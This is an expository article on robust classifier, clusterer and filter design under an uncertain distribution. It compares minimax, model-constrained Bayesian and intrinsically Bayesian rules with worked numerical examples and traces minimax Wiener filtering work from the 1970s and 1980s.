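# Robust classifiers and clusterers when the assumed distribution is uncertain: minimax, model-constrained Bayesian and intrinsically Bayesian rules

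## The design problem and the three rules

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements of an object to assign it to a class. For example, it might use gene activity to sort breast tumours into those with a good prognosis and those with a poor one. A clusterer divides a set of points into groups without using class labels. Engineers usually design classifiers and clusterers for one probability distribution, which they assume describes future objects, but that assumption may be wrong. In robust design, they start instead from a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one, and look for a single classifier or clusterer to use across the whole set.

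The minimax rule minimizes the cost under the worst distribution in the set. Two Bayesian rules instead minimize the average cost, weighting each distribution by how plausible it is. Model-constrained Bayesian robust (MCBR) design considers only designs that are optimal for some distribution in the set, while intrinsically Bayesian robust (IBR) design considers all designs. The ideas come from signal processing, where engineers in the 1970s had the same problem with filters, which recover a signal from noisy observations.

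### Classifiers and their errors

An object's features are its measurements, written as a list of numbers X. Its label Y is its class, which is 0 or 1 when there are two classes. The joint probability distribution of X and Y is called the feature-label distribution. It determines how common each class is and how the features vary within each class.

A classifier ψ gives a label ψ(X) to every possible X. Its error is the probability that this label is wrong, P(ψ(X) ≠ Y). For a given distribution of (X, Y), the classifier with the smallest error is called the Bayes classifier, and its error is the Bayes error. The Bayes error is usually above zero, because objects from different classes can have identical features. Despite its name, a Bayes classifier is defined for a single distribution and involves no averaging over rival distributions.

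The arithmetic is easiest when the features can take only a few values, or bins. Let c be the share of class 0 in the population, p_j the probability that a class-0 object falls in bin j, and q_j the same probability for a class-1 object. A classifier that labels bin j as 1 gets every class-0 object in that bin wrong, which adds c·p_j to its error. Labelling the bin 0 adds (1−c)·q_j instead. Each bin contributes separately, so the Bayes classifier can go bin by bin and pick whichever label adds less:

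> Bayes error = sum over all bins j of min{ c·p_j , (1−c)·q_j }

A designer who knows the feature-label distribution needs no data. Dougherty and Dalton (2013), in *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification*, treat this as one of two extremes. At the other extreme, the designer assumes nothing about the distribution, and a small sample supports almost no conclusions. The studies they have in mind typically start with 30,000 genes and fewer than 100 labelled samples.

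To show how little one can say without assumptions, they quote a guarantee for leave-one-out error estimation that holds for every possible distribution. Leave-one-out estimation trains a classifier on all the sample points but one, tests it on the point left out, and repeats this for every point. For a simple classifier that takes a majority vote in each bin, with 200 sample points, the guarantee is that the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true error is at most .506. This is useless, because always estimating the error as .5, without looking at the data, could never be off by more than .5.

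The useful cases lie between the extremes. The designer knows enough to rule out most distributions, but not enough to settle on one.

### Four steps, with the first one in doubt

Dalton, Benalcázar and Dougherty (2018), in *Optimal clustering under uncertainty*, break optimal design into four steps:

1. Define the random process.
2. Define the class of operators that may compete. An operator is whatever the engineer wants to design: a filter, a classifier or a clusterer.
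3. Choose a cost that measures how badly an operator performs on the process.
4. Find the operator with the lowest cost.

Their standard example is the Wiener filter, the classic method for recovering a signal from noise. The process is a pair of signals, one true and one observed, whose average behaviour does not change over time. The candidate operators are linear filters, and the cost is the mean squared error of the recovered signal. The solution follows from the power spectra, which describe how each signal's power is distributed across frequencies. For a classifier, the process is the feature-label distribution and the cost is the classifier's error. If any classifier is allowed, the fourth step yields the Bayes classifier. For a clusterer, the process generates points with hidden cluster labels, and the cost is the expected proportion of points put in the wrong cluster.

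Write C for the class of operators and γ(ψ) for the cost of operator ψ. The whole problem is then one line, in which "arg min" means "the operator that makes the following quantity smallest":

> ψ_opt = arg min over ψ ∈ C of γ(ψ)

In *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, Boluki, Qian and Dougherty (2018) require only a set of possible actions and a non-negative cost for each action under each candidate model. The scheme is general enough that the actions could also be drug treatments, with the patient's condition as the cost.

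The uncertainty arises at step 1. Let θ, called a state, be one candidate for the true distribution, and let Θ, called the uncertainty class, be the set of all states the designer considers possible. The class may contain two states or infinitely many. For example, in *Intrinsically Bayesian robust classifier for single-cell gene expression trajectories*, Karbalayghareh, Braga-Neto and Dougherty (2018) wanted to tell a normal gene network from a mutated one by following gene activity over time. They took the wiring of both networks as known, but they did not know the probability that a gene would randomly switch on or off, or the exact distribution of the measurements, so their uncertainty class contains a continuum of states.

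The cost now depends on the state as well as the operator, so it becomes γ_θ(ψ). Step 4 works when the state is known, because each operator then has a single cost and the operators can be ranked. It fails when there are several possible states, because each operator has a different cost for each state, and the operator that does better in one state may do worse in another. Before minimising, the designer has to reduce each operator's costs to a single number, such as the worst cost or the average.

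The weights for the average come from the prior, a probability distribution π(θ) over the states that describes how plausible the designer considers each one before any new data arrive. Qian, Yoon and colleagues (2023) note in *Knowledge-driven learning, optimization, and experimental design under uncertainty for materials discovery* that a designer who knows nothing beyond the uncertainty class can use a uniform prior, which gives every state equal weight. Many authors also use "prior probability" for the class share c, which is a feature of the population within one state and is separate from the designer's beliefs about which state is true.

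### The three definitions

The designer has a second decision to make besides worst or average: which operators may compete. Dalton and her co-authors use two sets. C is the full class of operators under consideration. C_Θ is a smaller set, containing only operators that are optimal for some state in Θ. An operator in C_Θ is state-optimal: there is at least one state in which nothing beats it. In this notation Dalton and colleagues define the three robust operators as follows, where E_θ is the average over the states, weighted by the prior:

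> Minimax: ψ_MM = arg min over ψ ∈ C_Θ of [ max over θ ∈ Θ of γ_θ(ψ) ]
>
> MCBR: ψ_MCBR = arg min over ψ ∈ C_Θ of E_θ[γ_θ(ψ)]
>
> IBR: ψ_IBR = arg min over ψ ∈ C of E_θ[γ_θ(ψ)]

The minimax rule considers only operators that are optimal for some state in Θ and chooses the one whose highest cost across Θ is lowest. MCBR considers the same operators but chooses the one with the lowest average cost. (Dougherty and Dalton call it "state-constrained" instead of "model-constrained".) IBR also minimizes average cost but isn't limited to these operators, so it can choose one that isn't optimal for any state.

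The minimax formula here takes the minimum only over state-optimal operators, those that are optimal for some state. This follows the early work on filters, which looked for the state whose own optimal filter had the best worst-case performance. Most readers today would expect "minimax" to mean an unrestricted minimum. Qian and colleagues take it over the full operator class, and *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust methods in signal processing, takes it over every feasible decision. When the problem has a saddle point, the restriction does not worsen the worst-case performance, because some state-optimal operator is then also the minimax choice among all operators. Without a saddle point, the restriction can make the worst-case performance much worse.

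All three rules choose an operator once and do not change it afterwards. Wang and her co-authors would call this robust rather than adaptive design. In their example, an adaptive driver in fog keeps checking how thick the fog is and adjusts the lights to match, while a robust driver goes slowly throughout. The Bayesian rules can still take in data if the designer updates the prior to a posterior, the probability distribution over the states given the data, and averages over that instead. A classifier that minimises the average error under the posterior is an optimal Bayesian classifier (OBC). Karbalayghareh and colleagues describe the choice between prior and posterior as the only difference between an IBR classifier and an OBC.

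### An example with two bins and two states

Suppose a medical test gives a low reading (bin 1) or a high one (bin 2), and people are either healthy (class 0) or have a disease (class 1). The designer thinks the population is in one of two states, A or B, with the joint probabilities below. The disease affects 40% of people in A and 70% in B.

| State | Bin 1, class 0 | Bin 1, class 1 | Bin 2, class 0 | Bin 2, class 1 |
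|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .40 | .25 | .20 | .15 |
| B | .20 | .30 | .10 | .40 |

The prior probability is .7 for state A and .3 for state B. With two bins and two labels, there are four classifiers: "always 0", "always 1", "0 then 1" (bin 1 is labeled 0 and bin 2 is labeled 1) and "1 then 0". In state A, the error of "0 then 1" is the proportion of class-1 people in bin 1 (.25) plus the proportion of class-0 people in bin 2 (.20), which gives .45. In state B, the same sum is .30 + .10 = .40. The average error is .7 × .45 + .3 × .40 = .435. The errors of the other classifiers are calculated the same way.

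| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Worst error | Average error | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | .40 | .70 | .70 | .49 | MCBR |
| Always 1 | .60 | .30 | .60 | .51 | Restricted minimax |
| 0 then 1 | .45 | .40 | .45 | .435 | IBR |
| 1 then 0 | .55 | .60 | .60 | .565 | None |

Class 0 is more probable in both bins in state A, and class 1 is more probable in both bins in state B, so the Bayes classifier is "always 0" for A and "always 1" for B. Restricted minimax and MCBR can choose only between these two classifiers, which make up C_Θ and both ignore the test result. Restricted minimax chooses "always 1" because its worst error is lower (.60 against .70), and MCBR chooses "always 0" because its average error is lower (.49 against .51).

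IBR picks "0 then 1", which has the lowest average error of the four classifiers and also the lowest worst-case error, .45 against .60 for the minimax choice, "always 1". The minimax rule as defined above excludes "0 then 1" because that classifier is optimal for neither state. The unrestricted minimax rule of Qian and of Wang would have chosen it too. In this example, even labelling people at random is better than "always 1", both in the worst case and on average, since its error is .50 in both states.

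Why does a classifier that is best in neither state win on average? Take the bins one at a time. In bin 1, label 0 is the better choice in state A, by .40 − .25 = .15, and label 1 is the better choice in state B, by .30 − .20 = .10. Weighted by the prior, that is .105 in favour of 0 and .03 in favour of 1, so bin 1 gets label 0. In bin 2, state A favours 0 by only .05 and state B favours 1 by .30. The weighted figures are .035 and .09, so bin 2 gets label 1. A state-optimal classifier has to side with the same state in both bins, even where that state has hardly any preference. (One can get the same answer by averaging A and B into a single "effective" distribution and finding its Bayes classifier.)

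### What carries over from the example

The IBR operator's average cost is always at least as low as the MCBR operator's, because IBR minimizes over all of C and MCBR only over the subset C_Θ. Dalton and colleagues conclude that nobody who has found an IBR clusterer would use an MCBR one, and that one would "very likely" not use a minimax one. The extra caution about minimax is justified because it minimizes worst-case cost rather than average cost. In clustering, MCBR also requires the designer to work out the whole set C_Θ and evaluate every clusterer in it, which they found computationally infeasible even in their simulations.

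The advantage in the worst case depends on the prior. "0 then 1" remains the IBR choice as long as the probability of state A is between .40 and about .86. If the designer instead puts .9 on A, "always 0" has the lowest average error, .43 against .445 for "0 then 1", so IBR picks "always 0", whose error in state B is .70. Unrestricted minimax does not use the prior, so it still picks "0 then 1". Its average error is .015 higher than that of the IBR choice, but its error in state B is .30 lower. *Robust Universal Inference*, which tests a minimax method on several estimation problems, calls this kind of trade-off "insurance-like" and reports that the increase in average error is typically small.

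Whether minimax's protection against the worst case is worthwhile depends on how far one trusts the prior and how much harm an error of .70 would do. Qian and colleagues note that minimax can perform poorly on average when the worst state is unlikely, because it gives that state full weight however small its probability.

An IBR operator need not be the best in any particular state either. *Efficient experimental design for uncertainty reduction in gene regulatory networks* states this limit for treatments that alter a gene network. In the two-bin example with the original prior, the IBR classifier's error is .05 higher than that of "always 0" if A is true, and .10 higher than that of "always 1" if B is true. A designer who could find out which state holds would avoid this extra error.

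Two bins and two states make for an extreme case, so the size of the gaps in the table should not be taken as typical. Dougherty and Dalton give a more realistic comparison, with two continuous features that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each class. The spread of each class is uncertain, and the average runs over a posterior. They compared three classifiers:

- The plug-in classifier, which is the Bayes classifier for the average parameter values, has a straight boundary between the classes and an expected error of .2078.
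- The best state-optimal classifier has a quadratic boundary, as the Bayes classifier for any single state in this model does, and an expected error of .2061.
- The best classifier of any kind has a more complicated boundary, which no single state would produce, and an expected error of .2007.

As in the two-bin example, the unrestricted search does better here because the classifier that is best on average is not the best for any single state. But the improvement is about half a percentage point, a tenth of the gap between MCBR and IBR in the table.

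## Minimax filters for signals with uncertain spectra, 1976 to 1985

Much of the early engineering work on worst-case design dealt with linear filters. In that work, a minimax filter is the one with the smallest worst-case error among all linear filters. Limiting the search to state-optimal filters would usually have made no difference, because most of the problems had a saddle point, which the two-bin classifier example lacks.

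### The Wiener filter

Suppose an engineer wants to recover a signal from an observation of the signal plus noise. As in the standard Wiener problem, the average behaviour of both the signal and the noise stays the same over time. Here the two are also uncorrelated. The signal has power spectrum S(ω) and the noise has power spectrum N(ω), where ω is the frequency.

A linear filter multiplies each frequency by a gain H(ω). A gain of 1 lets everything at that frequency through, and a gain of 0 blocks it. The mean squared error of the recovered signal is

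> e(S, N; H) = (1/2π) ∫ [ (1 − H)² S + H² N ] dω

The first term is signal that the filter removes, and the second is noise that it lets through. Each frequency contributes separately, so the engineer can choose the best gain one frequency at a time, much as the Bayes classifier goes bin by bin. The result is the Wiener filter:

> H = S / (S + N), with error e*(S, N) = (1/2π) ∫ S N / (S + N) dω

Its gain is close to 1 where the signal is much stronger than the noise and close to 0 where it is much weaker. This version is noncausal, meaning it estimates the signal at each moment from observations both before and after that moment. It therefore suits stored recordings and images, but not live signals.

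An example with two frequency bands shows what can go wrong. The error is the sum over the two bands, the noise has power 1 in each, and the signal has a total power of 2. The engineer assumes that the signal has power 1.8 in band 1 and 0.2 in band 2, so the Wiener gains are 1.8/2.8 = .64 and 0.2/1.2 = .17. The table compares this filter with one that has a gain of 1/2 in both bands.

| True signal power (band 1, band 2) | Error of the filter for (1.8, 0.2) | Error with gain 1/2 | Lowest possible error |
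|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.0 | .70 | 1.00 | .67 |
| 1.8, 0.2 | .81 | 1.00 | .81 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2, 1.8 | 1.72 | 1.00 | .81 |
| 0.0, 2.0 | 1.83 | 1.00 | .67 |

If the assumption is right, the first filter's error is .81. If the true split is the reverse, its error is 1.72, because it removes most of the signal in band 2 and lets in noise through band 1. That is only a little better than using no filter, which would leave the full noise power of 2. A filter with a gain of 1/2 in both bands loses a quarter of the signal power (.5) and lets in a quarter of the noise power (.5), so its error is 1.0 however the signal is split.

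### From Wald and Huber to uncertain spectra

Abraham Wald developed the general theory of minimax decisions in the 1940s. He treated a statistical problem as a game in which the statistician chooses a procedure and an opponent, "nature", chooses the true distribution.

Engineers took up the idea in the following decade. Kassam and Poor (1984), in *Robust Techniques for Signal Processing*, trace it to Lotfi Zadeh's 1954 proposal of minimax solutions for filtering under uncertainty and to Yovits and Jackson's 1955 work on filters for imprecisely known spectra. In their account, these early researchers saw minimax as a reasonable way to handle unknown inputs but did not explicitly consider that a filter designed for a nearly correct model might perform badly.

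That concern came from the statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber. In 1964 and 1965 Huber published minimax methods for data that mostly follow an assumed distribution but include a small fraction ε from an unknown one. One of these methods tests which of two distributions produced a sample. The standard test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so a single outlier can outweigh the rest. Huber's test first limits each ratio to a fixed range.

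In 1976 V. P. Kuznetsov applied worst-case design to the matched filter, which detects a pulse of known shape, such as a radar echo, in noise. The usual matched filter has a gain proportional to P/N, where P is the pulse's strength and N the noise power at each frequency. Its gain is therefore very high where there is almost no noise, and detection suffers if the real pulse is weak there. Kuznetsov allowed the pulse to differ from its assumed shape by a limited total squared amount. Kassam and Poor report that the filter with the best worst-case signal-to-noise ratio then has a gain proportional to P/(N + σ), where the constant σ grows with the allowed distortion. This is the usual filter for the assumed pulse, designed as if the noise included some extra white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. If the noise is already white, adding σ only rescales the gain, so the usual filter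 is already the robust one.

In 1977, Kassam and Lim studied Wiener filtering when the engineer knows the total power of the signal and of the noise, and an upper and a lower limit for each spectrum at every frequency. They derived the minimax filter for this "band model" by finding a saddle point. In *On Robust Wiener Filtering* (1980), Vincent Poor extended the approach to more general classes of spectra.

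### Why a saddle point makes the minimax filter state-optimal

Here a state is a pair of spectra, one for the signal and one for the noise. A saddle point consists of one pair (S_L, N_L) from the uncertainty class and one filter H_R such that, for every other pair (S, N) in the class and every other filter H,

> e(S, N; H_R) ≤ e(S_L, N_L; H_R) ≤ e(S_L, N_L; H)

The left-hand inequality means that H_R has its largest error at (S_L, N_L), so its error there is an upper bound for the whole class. The right-hand inequality means that no filter has a lower error at that pair, so no filter has a lower worst-case error than H_R. It also means that H_R is the Wiener filter for (S_L, N_L). The minimax filter is therefore state-optimal, even though the search covered all linear filters.

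In the two-band example, the pair is the even split (1, 1) and the known noise. Its Wiener filter has a gain of 1/2 in both bands and an error of 1.0 for every split. Every other filter has an error above 1.0 at the even split, so no other filter can guarantee an error of 1.0 or less.

To find such a pair, the engineer looks for the least favourable state, where e*, the error that remains even with the best filter, is highest. In the last column of the table, this is the even split, where signal and noise are hardest to separate.

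Kassam and Poor give the general result from Poor's 1980 paper. If the classes of signal and noise spectra are convex, a pair of spectra and its Wiener filter form a saddle point exactly when the pair is least favourable. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The band model is convex because any weighted average of two spectra within its limits is also within them.

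The two-band example shows why convexity matters. On a plot of error against the signal power in band 1, from 0 to 2, the error of any one filter is a straight line, because its gains are fixed and its error changes linearly with the power in each band. The lowest possible error is a curve that rises from .67 to a peak of 1.0 at the even split and falls back to .67. Each Wiener filter's line touches the curve at the split for which the filter is optimal and lies above it everywhere else. The line for the filter designed for the (1.8, 0.2) split touches the curve at .81 and rises to 1.83 when all the power is in band 2. The line that touches the curve at its peak is flat, so that filter's error never exceeds 1.0.

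The argument still works if the class is only part of this range. Suppose the engineer knows that band 1 has between 1.4 and 1.8 of the signal power. The least favourable split in that range is (1.4, 0.6). The line for its filter slopes downwards towards 1.8, so the filter's error is highest at (1.4, 0.6).

To filter robustly on a convex class, one therefore finds the least favourable pair of spectra and then builds the ordinary Wiener filter for it. For many classes, Huber had in effect already done the first step. If the total powers are fixed, dividing each spectrum by its total power gives a probability density over frequencies. The Wiener gain S/(S + N) is then the probability that a randomly drawn frequency came from the signal's density rather than the noise's, when the two have prior weights proportional to their powers. Poor showed that the least favourable spectra are the two densities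 that are hardest to tell apart from such a draw in Huber's problem, each multiplied by its total power.

Poor (1981), in *Annual Progress Report*, gives a short proof for a broad family of classes that Huber and Volker Strassen had studied. Let R be the ratio of signal to noise at each frequency under the least favourable pair. Huber and Strassen had shown that the least favourable signal in the class has the most power at frequencies where R is low. The least favourable noise likewise has the most power where R is high. The Wiener filter for this pair has a gain of R/(1 + R), so it removes most of the signal where R is low and lets through most of the noise where R is high. Therefore, no other signal in the class loses more power to the filter, and no other noise leaks more power through it.

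### How the kind of uncertainty changes the filter

The robust filter depends on what the engineer is unsure about. Kassam and Poor describe several models of this uncertainty, and three of them lead to simple filters.

In the p-point model, the engineer has measured the signal power and the noise power in each of several frequency bands, but does not know how the power varies within a band. The robust filter has a constant gain in each band, equal to the signal's share of the total power there. Its error depends only on the measured powers, so it is the same for every pair of signal and noise spectra consistent with them.

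In the contamination model, which follows Huber, a share 1 − ε of each spectrum has the assumed shape, and the remaining share ε can have any shape. The robust filter is the ordinary Wiener filter with its gain limited at both ends. The engineer raises the gain to k′ wherever it would fall below that value, in case there is unexpected signal, and lowers it to k″ wherever it would rise above that value, in case there is unexpected noise. These limits correspond to those on the likelihood ratios in Huber's test.

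In the third model, both spectra are known, but the signal and noise may be correlated in an unknown way, as when a radar echo arrives along several paths. George Moustakides and Kassam found that the minimax filter then passes a frequency completely if the signal is stronger than the noise there, and otherwise blocks it.

Sometimes the robust filter is the same as the ordinary one. Levy and Nikoukhah, in *Robust Least-Squares Filtering With a Relative Entropy Constraint*, considered all models within a fixed relative entropy of the assumed one, where relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. They found that the worst model in this neighbourhood increases the error but doesn't change which noncausal filter is best, so the ordinary Wiener filter is already minimax, meaning that no other linear filter has a lower worst-case error. Recent distributionally robust filters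 often use similar neighbourhoods.

### How much protection is worth in numbers

In the thesis *Topics in Robust Statistical Signal Processing*, supervised by Poor, Vastola (1982) compared ordinary and robust filters over a wide range of spectra. In the main examples, the signal's power is concentrated at low frequencies and the noise is spread much more widely. The table gives the output signal-to-noise ratio (signal power divided by mean squared error) in decibels (dB) for three cases calculated from the thesis's formulas and spectra. Higher is better, and a difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten.

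| Case | No filter | Ordinary filter, assumption right | Ordinary filter, worst case | Robust filter, assumption right | Robust filter, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only band powers known; signal and noise equally strong | 0 | 5.4 | −0.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% contamination; signal and noise equally strong | 0 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% contamination; signal 1,000 times stronger | 30 | 31.5 | 15.9 | 30.1 | 30.0 |

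In the first case, the noise has ten times the bandwidth of the signal. The engineer knows only the total power of each and the share that falls in one low-frequency band, which is half for the signal and about 6% for the noise. The ordinary filter can leave the signal noisier than before. Compared with it, the robust filter does 1.2 dB worse if the assumed spectra are right and 4.7 dB better in the worst case. Vastola prefers the robust filter here unless the engineer is extremely sure of the assumed spectra.

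In the other two cases the noise is 1,000 times as wide as the signal, and the comparison depends on the strength of the signal. When signal and noise are equally strong, the robust filter gives up 2.2 dB if the assumption is right and gains only 0.5 dB in the worst case, a trade few engineers would accept. When the signal is 1,000 times stronger, the robust filter gives up 1.4 dB and gains about 14 dB in the worst case. But it lets nearly everything through, and its output is hardly better than the unfiltered signal, so the engineer mainly learns from the minimax calculation that filtering isn't worth the risk here.

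Vastola also found that robust design makes practically no difference when a contaminated signal arrives in perfectly white noise, where the ordinary and robust filters differ by at most 0.01 dB. He attributes this to the infinite total power of ideal white noise. When the noise was white only up to a very high frequency, the results resembled those for his other examples. He concludes that the robust filter is generally preferable when the spectra are uncertain, but that there are enough exceptions to make caution advisable.

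### Filters that cannot use the future

A live system such as a radar tracker needs a causal filter, which uses only past and present observations. Vastola and Poor extended the theory to such filters in *Robust Wiener-Kolmogorov Theory* (1984). They also covered predictors, which estimate the signal some steps ahead, and smoothers, which estimate it after a fixed delay.

The two-step design still works. The version of the theorem in Vastola's thesis requires both classes to be convex, the signal's power to have an upper limit, and the spectra in at least one class to stay above some positive level at every frequency. A little white background noise is enough to meet the last condition. The practical difficulty is finding the least favourable pair, because the lowest error of a causal filter has no general formula, unlike that of a noncausal one.

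Predicting a noise-free signal one step ahead is an exception. The lowest possible error is

> exp{ (1/2π) ∫ log S(ω) dω }

where the integral runs over frequencies from −π to π. For a given total power, this is largest when S is flat. The least favourable spectrum is therefore, in this sense, the flattest in the class. That makes sense because a signal with a completely flat spectrum is white noise, whose past is no help in predicting its next value. Kassam and Poor give an application in which the engineer knows only the signal's power and how strongly it correlates with itself at delays of 1 to m steps. The minimax linear predictor uses only the last m values and ignores everything older.

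Causal filters can be fragile too. In one of Vastola's examples, with a narrow-band signal in white noise, assuming the wrong signal spectrum could degrade the ordinary causal filter's performance by as much as 3 dB. When the signal was more than about 6 dB stronger than the noise, the filter could do significantly worse than no filter at all.

### What fails in the two-bin example

In the medical-test example, states A and B alone do not form a convex class, because the class contains no mixtures of the two. State A is the least favourable because its Bayes error is .40, compared with .30 for B. But the Bayes classifier for A, "always 0", has an error of .70 in state B. This violates the left-hand inequality of the saddle point, which requires the classifier to have its highest error in state A.

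Among the four classifiers, "0 then 1" has the lowest worst error, .45, but a designer who may randomise can do slightly better. Label every low reading 0, and label each high reading 1 with probability 6/7 and 0 with probability 1/7. The errors are then equal:

> State A: .25 + (6/7)(.20) + (1/7)(.15) = .443
>
> State B: .30 + (6/7)(.10) + (1/7)(.40) = .443

No classifier has a lower worst error. Suppose 6/7 of the people in a mixed population come from A and 1/7 from B. The Bayes error for this mixture is also .443. A classifier's error in the mixture is the weighted average of its errors in A and B, so at least one of those errors must be .443 or more.

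The unrestricted minimax classifier is thus a Bayes classifier for a mixture with a weight of 6/7 on A. In that mixture both labels are equally good for a high reading, so choosing between them at random is as good as always choosing one. If the designer considered every mixture of A and B possible, the class would be convex, this mixture would be its least favourable state, and there would be a saddle point. That assumption could be reasonable for a clinic, which might serve a mixture of two populations, but not when A and B are rival theories about a single population, because the designer then does not believe that a mixture of them could be true.

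The same failure can occur with filters. Suppose the only splits in the two-band example are (1.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.8). Each split's own Wiener filter has a worst error of 1.72. The filter with a gain of 1/2 still has a worst error of 1.0, but is no longer state-optimal because the even split isn't in the class. Unlike a choice between two labels, a gain can take any value between 0 and 1, so the filter's designer does not have to randomise.

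Some filtering problems do require randomisation. Kassam and Poor describe work by Martin and Mintz on Kalman–Bucy filters, which track the changing state of a system such as a moving target. If only the strength of the noise is uncertain, the minimax filter is, as usual, the ordinary one for the least favourable noise. If the equations of motion are uncertain, the minimax solution chooses at random among several such filters. The error no longer depends linearly on the unknown quantities, so the argument from linearity doesn't apply.

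### Is minimax too pessimistic?

Eldar and Merhav (2003), in *Robust Linear Estimation Under a Minimax MSE-Ratio Criterion*, object that minimax methods sometimes perform disappointingly. Conditions in the worst state may be so poor that no filter can help much. A filter chosen for that state is then less accurate in all the others, where a better choice would have made a real difference.

They propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. A filter's regret in a given state is its error minus the lowest possible error in that state, so unavoidable error is not counted.

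A single frequency band shows the difference. In this example, the noise power is 1 and the signal power can be anywhere from 0 to 3. The minimax filter is designed for the strongest signal and has a gain of 3/4. The filter with the smallest worst-case regret has a gain of 1/2. This follows from Eldar and Merhav's formula, which gives a gain of 1 − 1/√((1 + l)(1 + u)) for signal powers between l and u.

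| Signal power | Lowest possible error | Minimax filter: error (regret) | Regret filter: error (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .56 (.56) | .25 (.25) |
| 1 | .50 | .63 (.13) | .50 (0) |
| 3 | .75 | .75 (0) | 1.00 (.25) |

The minimax filter has no regret when the signal is at its strongest, but it lets in a lot of unnecessary noise when there is no signal. The regret filter has equal regret at these two extremes. It is also state-optimal here, since it is the Wiener filter for a signal power of 1. However, its worst error is 1.00, compared with .75 for the minimax filter.

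Eldar and Merhav had studied this difference in an earlier paper. In 2003 they turned to the ratio of a filter's error to the lowest possible error, reasoning that an extra error of 0.1 matters more when the best filter has an error of 0.2 than when it has an error of 5. The ratio causes problems when the lowest possible error is zero. In the single-band example, this happens when there is no signal, and any filter with a gain above 0 then has an infinite ratio. Minimising the worst ratio would therefore mean blocking the band completely.

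They tested the methods by simulation on ten-value stretches of a signal in white noise. Every method except a benchmark filter that knew the signal's true statistics had to estimate them from the same noisy data. Averaged over 1,000 noise samples, the ratio method came close to the benchmark at low and intermediate signal-to-noise ratios. It did better there than the minimax filter, the difference-regret filter and a filter that treated the estimated statistics as exact. These results support their point about typical performance but don't test minimax's worst-case guarantee.

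The regrets in the two-bin example, found by subtracting .40 from each error in A and .30 from each error in B, are as follows:

| Classifier | Regret in A | Regret in B | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | .40 | .40 |
| Always 1 | .20 | 0 | .20 |
| 0 then 1 | .05 | .10 | .10 |
| 1 then 0 | .15 | .30 | .30 |

If the designer cannot randomise, the regret rule gives "0 then 1", the same classifier as IBR and unrestricted minimax. If the designer may randomise, the two worst-case rules give different classifiers. The designer gets the smallest worst-case regret, .08, by using "0 then 1" with probability .8 and "always 1" with probability .2, which gives errors of .48 in A and .38 in B. The randomised minimax classifier has an error of .443 in both states, but its regret in B is .143.

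The minimax classifier is a Bayes classifier for a mixture with a weight of about .86 on A, the state with the higher Bayes error, while the regret classifier uses a weight of .40. Both weights are determined by the error table alone and don't depend on how likely A is. With the original prior of .7 on A, the average error is .443 for the minimax classifier, .450 for the regret classifier and .435 for the IBR choice, "0 then 1".

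## The best average among state-optimal designs: filters and classifiers, 1999 to 2005

A minimax filter is the same whether its worst state is almost certain or very unlikely. In the late 1990s, Edward Dougherty, Artyom Grigoryan and their co-workers began to account for these probabilities. They put a prior on the states and looked for the state-optimal filter with the best average performance, a rule now called MCBR. Dougherty and three co-authors applied it to classifiers in 2005.

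### Cleaning up black-and-white images

The work began with binary images, in which every pixel is black or white. A binary window filter restores a noisy image one pixel at a time, using the observed pixels in a small window to decide the original colour of the centre pixel. A 3 × 3 window can show 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so the filter is a table of 512 decisions. The optimal filter chooses the more probable original colour for each pattern, which makes it a Bayes classifier with the patterns as bins and the two colours as labels.

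In *Binary filter design*, Dougherty, Grigoryan and colleagues (1998) studied what happens when a binary filter has to be used in an imaging environment that differs from the one it was designed for. They put a prior distribution on the parameters of the images and the noise.

A single pattern shows how a prior affects the choice. Suppose that among pixels with white neighbours, 1% were originally black, and that noise turns a proportion θ of white pixels black but never turns a black pixel white. A filter that keeps every lone black pixel is wrong at .99θ of these positions, while one that removes them all is wrong at .01. Keeping them is therefore optimal when θ is below about 1%, and removing them is optimal when it is higher.

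Suppose the noise rate is 0.1% with probability .8 and 10% with probability .2. The average error is .0206 if the filter keeps lone pixels and .0100 if it removes them. The filter for the noisy state is better on average, even though that state is less likely, because choosing the wrong filter adds far more error there.

### The maximally robust state

In *Design and analysis of robust binary filters*, Grigoryan and Dougherty (1999) scored each state by how well its optimal filter performs in the other states and how probable those states are. They derived exact expressions for the score under a model of sparse noise and proposed a simplified model for finding robust states from data.

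The score is easiest to write down in the form they used two years later for linear filters. Let ψ_θ′ be the optimal filter for a design state θ′. If the true state is θ, using ψ_θ′ instead of the optimal filter increases the error by

> κ(θ′, θ) = γ_θ(ψ_θ′) − γ_θ(ψ_θ)

The "mean robustness" of θ′ is the average of this increase over all θ, weighted by the prior. Despite the name, a lower value means greater robustness. The state with the lowest value is the maximally robust state, and its optimal filter is the MCBR filter.

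The increase κ is the same quantity as the regret in Eldar and Merhav's work on minimax filters. Minimising the worst regret can lead to a different filter from minimising the worst error. With averages there is no such difference:

> mean robustness of θ′ = E_θ[γ_θ(ψ_θ′)] − E_θ[γ_θ(ψ_θ)]

The last term is the average of the lowest possible errors. It doesn't depend on θ′, so the design state with the smallest average regret also has the smallest average error.

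### Linear filters

Grigoryan and Dougherty (2001), in *Bayesian robust optimal linear filters*, extended the method to linear filters. Their general theory expresses the optimal filter through the correlation between the wanted signal and a version of the observation broken down into white noise. For signals whose average behaviour does not change over time, the robustness depends only on power spectra. In the noncausal Wiener problem with uncorrelated signal and noise, the increase in error works out as

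> κ(θ′, θ) = (1/2π) ∫ (H_θ′ − H_θ)² (S_θ + N_θ) dω

where H_θ is the Wiener gain for state θ. A wrong gain therefore does most harm at frequencies where the observation is strong.

The maximally robust state depends on both the spectra and the prior, as the earlier two-band filter shows. Let the signal power in the two bands be (1.8, 0.2), (1, 1) or (0.2, 1.8), with noise of power 1 in each band. If the probabilities are .8, .1 and .1, the maximally robust state is (1.8, 0.2), because its filter has an average error of .95, while the filter for (1, 1) has an error of 1.00 in every state. If the probabilities are .7, .15 and .15, the first filter's average error rises to 1.01, and (1, 1) becomes the maximally robust state even though its probability is only .15.

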